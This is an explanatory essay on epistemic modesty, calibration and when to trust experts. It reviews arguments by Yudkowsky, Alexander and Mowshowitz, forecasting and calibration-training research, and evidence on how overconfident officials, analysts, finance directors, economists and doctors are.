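Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, criticises epistemic modesty more broadly in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He agrees that hardly anyone can outguess the price of a heavily traded share, because whoever spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. But someone who knows better than a hospital's doctors can't earn millions by saving more patients, so the hospital's mistakes can last. He wants people to ask what incentives an institution has before deciding how far to trust it. He applied this to the Bank of Japan, which he thought should be printing more money, although he isn't an economist.

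*Book review* (2017), a blog post, describes the book as a middle way between too much respect for powerful institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders. The post also points out that if the average voter could easily see how to fix these problems, someone would probably have fixed them. People who think they have found a fix therefore need decent evidence that they are better judges than average.

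Yudkowsky mainly objects that modesty does not distinguish good reasoning from bad. Suppose someone has studied common reasoning mistakes and practised avoiding them. A modest critic may reply that cranks also trust their methods, so this person should expect to be only as accurate as the average person who trusts their own methods. Yudkowsky applies the same rule to sleep. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If a third of the people who think they are awake are dreaming, the rule implies that you should be only 67% sure that you are awake. He thinks this is absurd, because people who are awake have evidence that dreamers lack, even if dreamers can't tell the difference.

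Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters that a crank could misuse his advice. Programmers say that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is difficult to write bad code, and he thinks the same is true of rules for thinking. He asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do, and the man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky concluded that even modest people sometimes trust their own judgement over the majority's, and that they have no rule for when to do it.

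This is a good argument against treating everyone's opinion as equally reliable. Lewis doesn't do that, and he would count a good record of predictions as evidence of reliability. He and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about what else should count. Knowing that you reason better than a central bank is much harder than knowing that you are awake. Having read about cognitive biases is weak evidence of good reasoning, because plenty of poor reasoners have read about them too. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had considered testing his approach in a forecasting tournament.

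Yudkowsky admits that he has misjudged himself. He once spent two months writing a lesson on the sunk cost fallacy. After hearing his reasons, his colleague Anna Salamon still thought they should find some volunteers and improvise. He overruled her, and the lesson failed. Afterwards he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard him out. He notes that deferring to whoever had the better reputation wouldn't have helped, because outsiders would have rated him above her at the time.

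Yudkowsky also thinks that many people are modest because they are afraid. He calls this "anxious underconfidence", a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences. He describes a job-seeker who had programmed in every previous job but wanted to study for three months before trying an interview. Yudkowsky suggested going to one interview to see what happened. Another person was training as a nurse, despite liking physics, because nursing felt certain to work out. Yudkowsky's test for this fear is whether people avoid checking their pessimistic predictions even when checking is easy. He adds that people resent anyone who aims above their apparent status, so they criticise overconfidence much more readily than underconfidence.

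Yudkowsky says that in person he spends about 90% of his time telling people to be more ambitious and 10% warning them about overconfidence, though he finds internet commenters often overconfident. Those proportions are his own impressions, and the people who talk to him may be unusual. One critic thought overconfidence was far more common in the world at large. If half of a population is 90% sure of something and the other half is 90% sure of the opposite, half of them must be wrong, so on average they are much too confident. Both observations could be accurate, in which case the same advice will help some people and harm others.

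### Experts who only repeat the base rate

Kuhn worries about people who defer to experts, but experts can also lean too heavily on simple rules. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a security guard at a pillow shop that burglars almost never visit. The noises the guard hears keep turning out to be the wind, so he eventually stops checking, and he is right 99.9% of the time. But the shop could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it and be right just as often.

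Alexander also describes an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes see worrying signs and warn the queen. Others secretly assume the volcano won't erupt. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the people who always reassure her, so after 500 years only they remain. Then the volcano erupts and everyone dies.

Brier scores wouldn't have helped the queen much. Suppose that over 1,000 years, an honest expert gives a 5% warning in twenty years, including the year of the one eruption, and says 0% in the rest. Her warnings are perfectly calibrated, and they identify years when the risk is 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000, which could justify moving people off the island. Her average score is 0.00095, where lower is better. An expert who says 0% every year scores 0.00100, which is almost as good, and until the eruption he has a perfect score,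 better than hers.

Alexander's other concern is false consensus. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that a new disease won't become a pandemic might ask several experts, hear the same from all of them, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts all relied on the same rule, their agreement adds no evidence. Lewis warned about the same double counting, but here a rule of thumb is counted repeatedly rather than a colleague's opinion.

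Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replies that ignoring rare dangers is often sensible. Alexander describes a doctor who tells every patient that their symptoms are nothing, and who misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. Mowshowitz estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in forty years. If she misses three cancers, one of them incurable, she has made one preventable error for every 80,000 patients and spared the others many needless tests. He also doubts that real rules of thumb are right 99.9% of the time. A sceptic who dismisses every strange-sounding medical claim might be right only 90% of the time. In Alexander's story of a queen whose experts fail to warn of a volcanic eruption, Mowshowitz blames the queen, because the experts were only responding to what she rewarded.

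A former lifeguard who commented on Mowshowitz's post showed why a high success rate can mean little. He scanned the pool every 15 to 30 seconds and estimated about a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone was drowning on any one scan. A lifeguard who never looked and assumed nobody was drowning would therefore be right about 99.999% of the time. The lifeguards at his pools made a few rescues each summer, and nobody drowned.

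Alexander's argument is about people whose job is to notice exceptions, so it doesn't follow that an amateur who thinks they have found one is right. He recommends a rock that says "your ridiculous-sounding contrarian idea is wrong" to anyone who is often tempted by such ideas. He objects only to experts who add nothing to the rock's advice.

### Objections to Kuhn

Readers of Kuhn's essay accused him of survivorship bias, or drawing lessons from successes while overlooking failures. He describes two occasions when the simple rule was wrong but doesn't say how often it has saved him from a mistake. The Hacker News commenter's point about memory is a version of this objection. Kuhn concedes that most attempts to outdo the rules fail, but his examples can't show how often his own would succeed.

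Another reader pointed out that startup valuations vary so wildly that nobody can know whether Kuhn's judgement of Wave was right or lucky. Xu's method gives a rough idea of how much evidence one success provides. Someone choosing between two companies by tossing a coin would pick the better one half the time, and someone who was never wrong would pick it every time, so a single good pick is at most 2 to 1 evidence of skill. Kuhn's actual estimate favoured Theorem, so he put together his case for Wave after he knew the result.

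Kuhn's argument depends on the information he had at the time, and readers questioned that too. One argued that many systems are already close to their best, especially where competition is strong, and that even insiders rarely understand them well enough to improve them. Employees of failing startups also spend far more time with the founders than investors do, yet many still believe in the company. Unlike most job applicants, though, Kuhn had some inside knowledge of both companies he was comparing.

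A Hacker News user raised a different problem. Venture capitalists expect most of the companies they back to fail, and they cover their losses with a few big successes. So an employee who doubts that their company will succeed may agree with its investors. The employee holds shares in only one company, so they may be right to value them less than an investor with fifty companies would, even if both agree on the odds.

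Repeated failure can also do lasting harm. One commenter on the essay wrote that people who trust their own judgement and keep being wrong may lose the ability to trust it at all. The commenter thought that following the simple rules most of the time preserves the confidence to break them later. Kuhn's advice to try things when failure is cheap only partly addresses this, since a failure that costs little money can still be discouraging.

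Another reader agreed with Kuhn that people treat underconfidence too kindly. Her boss once told her that she underestimated how good she was at writing the company's emails. When she thanked him, he said it wasn't a compliment. She realised that underrating herself was making her worse at her job, but she didn't decide to be bolder in general. She now tries to treat overconfidence and underconfidence like darts that land too far to one side or the other, and to look at where they landed.

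## The case for measuring your own accuracy instead

General advice to be bolder or more cautious helps only people who err in the opposite direction. An overconfident person who follows Kuhn may become less accurate, and so may an underconfident person who follows the Hacker News commenter. A third view is that people should find out which way they err, and by how much, before they change anything.

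The same person may need advice to be less confident on some questions and more confident on others. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts about the populations of large cities. The analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges but underconfident when they judged whether one city was larger than another.

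Don Moore, the psychologist who reviewed overconfidence research with Healy, argues in *Perfectly Confident Leadership* (2021) that people should be as confident as the facts justify and no more. Confident people do succeed more often, but he suspects that this is largely because able people have more reason to be confident. He and his colleagues told randomly chosen people that they would do well on a maths test and told others that they would do badly. Observers who knew that the groups were chosen at random still expected the confident group to do better, but the two groups did about equally well. Trivia quizzes and tests of physical endurance gave similar results.

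Moore accepts that confidence helps when it persuades someone to enter a competition they go on to win, which is close to Kuhn's concern. But people can take risks without overrating their chances. Moore quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who would always accept a 10% chance of a hundredfold return while expecting to lose nine times out of ten.

*Stay calibrated*, a 2025 guide from the consultancy Behavioural Insights Team, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, thinks the habit has to include keeping score. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises his advice that people need to learn how wrong they were, in addition to reading the news and coming up with probabilities.

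Forecasting accuracy tends to persist from year to year, which suggests that it isn't mostly luck and that keeping score can be worthwhile. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. According to Kokotajlo, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. About 70% of the superforecasters, the top 2% each year, kept that status the following year.

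The project's forecasters also rated their own expertise on questions, but these ratings were much less informative. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found no strong relationship between the ratings and accuracy.

### Keeping a record

To keep a record of outlier beliefs, a person writes down four things before anyone knows the outcome: the belief, how likely they think it is, the consensus view, and the date they will check it. For example, someone who expects house prices to fall might write that the official index will be at least 10% lower at the end of next year, that she thinks this is 40% likely, and that economists put it at 10%. "House prices will crash" would be too vague, because she could later count almost any fall as a crash.

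If prices fall that far, her Brier score is 0.36 and the economists' score is 0.81. If they don't, she scores 0.16 and the economists score 0.01. By averaging these scores over many beliefs, she could see who had the better estimates. Without the consensus figure, she could learn whether she was well calibrated, but not whether disagreeing with economists made her more accurate. She may have to take that figure from a survey or a market price, or estimate it herself.

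Some beliefs can't be checked for months or years. For these, *Grading your own predictions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, recommends adding a dated note with a new probability whenever something relevant happens. The post reports that people who know how a decision turned out interpret all their old notes in light of the outcome.

The person can then use the record to adjust how confident they say they are. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a forum post, gives the example of someone who is right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure. They can start saying 65% whenever they have that feeling.

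### What twenty beliefs can show

The person in the argument for caution held twenty outlier beliefs, and four proved right, but she remembered being right about half of them. A written record would have corrected her memory but still left her unsure of her real ability, because with 4 right out of 20, the 95% interval for her true hit rate runs from about 6% to 44%.

| Beliefs that proved right | Hit rate | 95% interval |
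|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 80 of 400 | 20% | 16% to 24% |

At five outlier beliefs a year, she would need twenty years to reach a hundred, and her judgement might change in that time.

Even so, twenty beliefs can reveal large errors. Suppose she called each one 50% likely, the experts called each one 5% likely, and four proved true. If her figure had been right, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been 0.6%. If the experts' figure had been right, the chance of four or more would have been 1.6%. So she was almost certainly too confident, and the experts were probably too dismissive. Her Brier score would be 0.25 and theirs 0.18, where lower is better, but she would have beaten them with any figure between 5% and 35%.

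These calculations assume that the beliefs are independent. If ten of the twenty depend on the same theory about house prices, they may all fail together, and the record contains less evidence than its length suggests. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that someone making such judgements without learning the outcomes along the way can expect to be well calibrated only if they think the events are independent.

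People make many more ordinary predictions than unconventional ones, so they could practise calibration on the ordinary ones, or on trivia questions, and apply what they learn to their unconventional beliefs. This would work only if calibration is a skill that people can learn in one area and use in another.

### Training people to be calibrated

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave volunteers up to eleven sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. After each session, the researchers showed them their calibration curves and discussed the results with them for five or ten minutes. Calibration clearly improved, and nearly all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. But the improvement didn't always carry over to other tasks, and some people had needed no training.

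*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes an art history experiment in which some participants were told how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while others were taught about art. The feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The teaching did help with that, but it also made people more overconfident. Someone who reads up on a subject before rejecting the consensus may therefore gain knowledge and unjustified confidence together.

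The Good Judgment Project tested training on a much larger scale. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive or not receive an hour of training beforehand. The training taught them to use the outside view, average different opinions and use statistical models where possible. It also warned against overconfidence and excessive caution.

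| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Rounding accounts for the small mismatches in the first and third rows. Training roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and Moore and colleagues found no sign that the effect faded over the nine-month forecasting year. Forecasters still claimed certainty too readily. When they said 100%, they were right 84% of the time, less often than when they said 95%.

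Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared trained and untrained forecasters over four years and found that training also improved accuracy, with Brier scores better by 6% to 12% depending on the year. In the second year, 205 trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and 194 untrained ones averaged 0.39, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Trained people made their best forecasts when they reported using comparison classes, that is, taking the outside view. This is only a correlation, since forecasters chose which methods to use on which questions.

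But a record of your accuracy may not be enough. All the forecasters saw their Brier scores regularly, yet those with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than newcomers. Chess players get precise public ratings, and many still think they are better than their ratings show. Moore and colleagues suspect that feedback helped the training's effects last, but their experiment couldn't test this because everyone received feedback.

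The volunteers were also unusually educated and motivated, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts. Other studies of short training have had mixed results. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. They found that less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence. A two-minute briefing also helped national security officials. But Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement from either of the methods they tried, one of which gave people a score after every answer and told them after each block of questions whether they were over- or underconfident.

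### When training goes too far

Some training does make people underconfident. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave the same 500 general-knowledge questions to eight people who had studied calibration (including themselves), 12 untrained people, and 15 people they had trained three months to a year earlier.

The untrained group was right 68% of the time and 74% confident on average. All eight researchers were underconfident, averaging 75% correct and 68% confident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the researchers, themselves included, had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. The people they had trained were the best calibrated, but ten of the 15 were underconfident.

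The difficulty of the questions complicates this result. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the test was about as hard as the earlier training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the trained group might have been lucky. The researchers' one clear advantage was that their confidence changed more with the difficulty of the questions, though still less than it should have.

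Kelly and Mandel found a similar problem when they tested the Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three or four hours. Afterwards, the analysts' ranges were much better calibrated, but they had become even more underconfident about which city was larger. Analysts who improved on one test were no more likely to improve on the other. The course repeatedly warned about overconfidence and told people to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. Kelly and Mandel, who had no untrained group for comparison, think it mainly made analysts less confident without teaching them when to be confident. If they had tested only ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success.

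In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment with 300 people, a general shift towards caution was enough to improve calibration. The novice participants estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 pictures and learned the right answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw the predictions of an AI program that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged pictures without help.

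The experimenters showed three groups the AI's predictions in different forms. The first group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. The second saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the penalty term in the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. They got no better than the other groups at telling the cells apart, so they apparently copied the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells were difficult. This helped because they had started out much too certain, and the same display might well have worsened the calibration of people who started out too unsure. The experimenters tested everyone in a single session, so the effect may not last.

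Even the trained teams in the Good Judgment Project were 0.7 points overconfident on average, so the training didn't overcorrect. Individuals varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Some of this variation was chance, but many trained forecasters were probably underconfident, and another warning about overconfidence would have been bad advice for them.

### Why forecasters push averages towards 0 or 100%

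A group's average forecast can be too cautious even when every member is well calibrated. Suppose five forecasters all start by thinking an event is 50% likely. Each then learns a different, independent fact that favours the event by 7 to 3, so each is right to say 70%, and the average is 70%. But someone who knew all five facts would multiply the odds by 7/3 five times and get about 69 to 1, or nearly 99%.

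If all five had read the same newspaper article, they would have the same evidence, and the group's forecast should also be 70%. Members of most real groups share some of their evidence but not all of it, so forecasters often move the average part of the way towards 0 or 100%, which they call extremizing. One way to do this is to raise the odds to a power. For example, squaring odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, which turns 70% into 84%.

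The right power depends on how much information the forecasters share, and past results can help estimate it. The Good Judgment Project extremized its official forecasts. Moore and colleagues describe one of its methods, which adjusted for overlapping information and gave less weight to old forecasts. Kokotajlo reports that the project's combined forecasts did at least as well as its best superforecasters. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes such adjustments as a remedy for forecasters' biases.

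Extremizing affects how someone should read a consensus, but it doesn't give an individual a reason to be bolder, since each person's 70% was correct. If experts with different information give a claim 30% on average, squaring the odds turns this into about 16%. Someone who thinks the claim is 60% likely may therefore be further from the experts' combined evidence than from their average.

### Beliefs that are hard to score

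An obvious objection to keeping a record is that many important beliefs, such as the belief that a war was worth fighting, never clearly prove right or wrong. Moore and colleagues admit that people rarely have to make forecasts that can be scored, and even more rarely get prompt, clear feedback on them.

People can often derive a narrower prediction from a vague belief. Someone who thinks a popular drug doesn't work can predict that the next large trial will find no benefit over a placebo. The tournament also asked conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would conduct a nuclear test if the UN extended a sanctions list, and scored only the forecasts whose condition came true. When a contractor promised to remodel Moore's kitchen in three weeks, Moore wrote the forecast into the contract and offered a bonus for meeting it, and the contractor finished early.

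Testing a narrower prediction may still mislead, since a badly run trial can miss a real benefit. When a belief can't be tested at all, people have to rely on their record on other questions. Kokotajlo notes that forecasters who were accurate on some geopolitical questions tended to be accurate on others. But the gains from training often don't transfer. *Takeaways from calibration training* reports that its author was well calibrated, getting 75% of 63 judgements right at 80% confidence and 56% of 101 right at 60% confidence, but felt less so after switching to a different type of question.

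People may also record only the questions that are easy to score, such as sports results and elections, and their record then shows how well they predict those things. The tournament's organisers were selective too. They wanted questions with clear answers, generally within a year, and avoided events they thought were less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Many outlier beliefs are claims that experts consider less than 10% likely, so the project's results don't show how well its forecasters would have judged them.

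A rule made in advance can limit this problem. For example, a person could record every outlier belief that they argue for in public or spend money on, including those they have no clear way to check. Suppose they record thirty, of which four prove right, sixteen prove wrong and ten remain unresolved. Their hit rate for all thirty is then between 13%, if all the unresolved beliefs are false, and 47%, if all are true. If they had recorded only the twenty resolved beliefs, they would have seen a single hit rate of 20% instead of this range.

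## How accurate and how confident experts are, field by field

Someone who keeps a record of their own predictions still needs to know how reliable the experts they disagree with are. Experts can be inaccurate, more confident than their accuracy justifies, or both. If a chess grandmaster feels certain of winning but wins only 90% of those games, she is overconfident but still very good at chess.

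The difference between being inaccurate and being overconfident matters to anyone who disagrees with experts. Inaccurate experts' opinions are weak evidence, but if experts know a lot and overstate their certainty, a sceptic can treat their 90% confidence as 70% and should still think they are probably right.

### National security officials

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has assembled the largest public collection of probability judgements by security professionals, reported in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four defence colleges. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. This produced 63,130 judgements.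 In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the results don't depend on a few keen volunteers.

When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 classes were overconfident.

Friedman compared them with 775 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and with the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament. The Mechanical Turk group took the same survey as one class of officials, while the volunteers answered different and perhaps easier questions.

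| Stated probability | True, officials | True, Mechanical Turk | True, tournament volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

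They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were reading. Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that the terrorist group ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked the other half how likely the reverse was. Only one can be true, so the two average answers should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such questions, the sums averaged 110%. Friedman suspects that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. People weighing an unconventional belief may have the same problem, since they usually begin by asking whether it is true. An easy check would be to estimate, on another day, how likely the conventional view is.

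Friedman also tested a remedy by having 689 randomly chosen officials read a briefing at the start of the survey, while 643 others did not. The briefing explained that earlier classes had been overconfident, showed their calibration curve, and said that nearly all of them would have done better by being less certain. People spent about two minutes on it. Those who read it had an average score of 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who didn't. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. With the briefing, the average distance between an answer and 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23.

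That is a good improvement for a two-minute briefing, but a score of 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman couldn't tell whether the effect lasted. The briefing worked because nearly everyone who read it was overconfident. The same warning had made Canadian analysts even less confident on a test where they were already underconfident.

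The study's main weakness is that officials answered a survey quickly, whereas they put much more work into real decisions. An officer who knows a great deal about submarines may also know little about refugees from Venezuela. Friedman accepts that he measured intuition, but he thinks it matters because first impressions influence later analysis and officials in a crisis may have to rely on intuition alone. When he checked whether the format was to blame, he found that the officials were even more overconfident about future events than about current facts. When they used words instead of numbers, only 68% of the statements they called "almost certain" were true. But these checks don't measure how the same people would do with several weeks and a team of colleagues.

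### Intelligence reports

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from reports that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. Internal versions of the reports gave each forecast a numerical probability. For example, one analyst wrote that there was a 1 in 10 chance of either of two countries deciding to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged the outcomes.

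The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% on 94% of the forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.074, but they were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts much better calibrated by changing every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, with matching changes at the bottom of the scale. This cut the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The change is a form of extremizing, but here the individual forecasts were too close to 50% to begin with.

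The Canadian analysts were most underconfident on hard questions, where people are usually most overconfident, and on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this is because the analysts were accountable to others. A manager reviewed each forecast and had the final say, and the analysts normally consulted other experts and had to defend their work to sceptical readers.

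That may be right, but the Canadian analysts differed from Friedman's officials in other ways. They worked on subjects they knew well and chose what to forecast, whereas the officials had to answer whatever the survey asked. Some of the analysts' forecasts look fairly safe, such as one that intense distrust was almost certain to stop a country and a group from turning a relationship of convenience into a stronger alliance. Mandel and Barnes reply that easy questions can't explain the result, because underconfidence was worse on the hard ones. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, but including these raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

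Experts can be overconfident even when working on real reports. Friedman describes a study in which 199 American intelligence judgements about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. In another study, 99 American forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Friedman suggests that most officials are overconfident by instinct and that some organisations correct this, occasionally by too much. Nobody has tested this idea by randomly assigning strict reviewers to some analysts. Until someone does, it seems sensible to trust officials' reviewed forecasts more than their offhand remarks.

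### Political experts

The best-known evidence against experts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the experts gave each outcome a probability. They answered questions both inside and outside their speciality.

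Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of simple methods. One gave each outcome an equal chance, and others assumed that recent trends would continue. He also compared the experts with formal statistical models and with undergraduates who made predictions after reading a short briefing.

The experts beat the undergraduates but were only about as accurate as random guessing. Simple trend rules were more accurate than the experts, and formal models did better still. Specialists were no more accurate than experts from other fields who kept up with the news. *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, on the political science site Good Authority, describes a long-term study in which people also often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, even in their own areas.

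The experts were overconfident as well as inaccurate. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen. They also made many excuses for their wrong predictions, which may have kept them from learning much.

Tetlock divided the experts using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs explained events with a single theory and applied it confidently to new cases, while foxes took ideas from several sources and readily admitted exceptions. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range predictions in their own speciality, perhaps because the more they knew, the more support they could find for their theory.

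This is bad news for many people with outlier beliefs, who often have one theory that they think explains what everyone else has missed. It is also a problem for people who want to defer to experts, because they may hear from the wrong ones. According to The New Yorker, Tetlock found that pundits who give interesting interviews get more coverage, though being interesting has little to do with being right.

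Tetlock's results don't justify ignoring experts in general. He left out questions whose answers experts would have found obvious, and those are the questions on which experts have the biggest advantage over amateurs. A historian's opinion on whether a country had a revolution in 1848 is worth a lot, even if her forecast of one in the next five years is not. The undergraduates' poor results also show that a quick briefing doesn't bring a newcomer up to the experts' level. But well-read generalists have some reason to think they can forecast politics about as well as specialists.

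Mandel and Barnes report that Tetlock's best forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the Canadian analysts explained 76%. They note that Tetlock's experts knew he would analyse their answers only anonymously and as a group, so a bad forecast had no consequences for them. The two groups also answered very different questions, so the figures don't show how much of the gap was due to accountability.

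### Finance directors and economic forecasters

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed American finance directors every quarter from 2001 to 2011 and collected more than 13,300 predictions of the stock market's return over the following year. Each prediction came with a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges contained it.

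The finance directors' ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average. Based on past returns, they should have been about 42 points wide, and only 3.4% of the directors gave a range wider than that. Those who were too certain about the stock market also tended to be too certain about their own companies' projects.

This evidence is weaker than 13,300 predictions make it look. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so the predictions cover only about ten years of stock market history, including the financial crisis. In early 2008, none of 280 finance directors gave a range low enough to include the crash that followed. Yet even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of the returns fell inside the ranges.

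*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with later surveys. From late 2011 the ranges contained the return only 24% of the time, although there was no comparable crash. Over the whole period the figure was 31.5%. The finance directors weren't too optimistic, since they expected an average return of about 5% and that is what they got. Their central predictions alone would not have shown that their ranges were too narrow.

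Many of them answered the survey repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could see whether they learned from their mistakes. After a return fell outside their range, they made the next range about 2 points wider, when it needed to be more than 20 points wider. They widened it by 3 points after the first miss, and by the ninth they had stopped widening it at all. The people who were most overprecise at the start adjusted the least. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people who are sure the market is fairly predictable treat a surprise as bad luck, so each surprise changes their beliefs little.

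Professional economic forecasters are also overconfident. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them how likely it is that inflation or growth will fall in each of several ranges. In spring 2024, for example, they gave an average chance of 40% that inflation for the year would be between 2.5% and 2.9%. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed 16,559 forecasts going back to 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Like the finance directors, they showed little sign of optimism, according to a summary in the Psychology & Psychiatry Journal.

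In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, got a more mixed result from the same survey. For forecasts one to two years ahead, a typical error was 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters' stated uncertainty implied. For forecasts less than a year ahead, errors were somewhat smaller than implied. The evidence for overconfidence was fairly strong for growth, but the margin of error for inflation was so wide that the forecasters might have been well calibrated.

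The Berkeley researchers counted how often forecasters were right, while Del Negro measured how far off they were. If a forecaster is sure that inflation will be between 2.5% and 2.9% and it turns out to be 3%, the forecast is a complete failure by the first measure and a small error by the second. Forecasters can therefore be too confident in one narrow range and still have a reasonable idea of how wrong they might be.

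Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, trace these forecasters' mistakes to the weight they give to information that only they have. Kuhn's defence of confidence is most convincing when someone knows things that others don't, but professional forecasters appear to overrate that kind of knowledge.

### Doctors and weather forecasters

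*Who's more accurate*, a blog post by The Behavioral Scientist, quotes a comparison of weather forecasters and doctors from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When forecasters said there was a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time. When doctors said there was a 90% chance that a patient had pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it.

The doctors' figure may not be typical. They may have forgotten how rare pneumonia is, a mistake many doctors also make with positive tests. A doctor may also prefer raising a false alarm to missing a serious illness, and that preference may affect the number.

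Research on diagnosis in general has produced less extreme results. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies and found that doctors' and nurses' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, whatever their experience. Some studies found overconfidence and others found underconfidence. Only 33 of the 77 analysed calibration. Most used written descriptions of patients, and in one study nurses were less accurate and less confident with a realistic simulated patient than on paper.

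Doctors' confidence can also fall very little when cases get harder. In an online experiment, 118 American physicians diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They got 55% of the easier ones right and only 6% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10, so asking them how sure they were would have given a patient almost no indication of whether the diagnosis was right.

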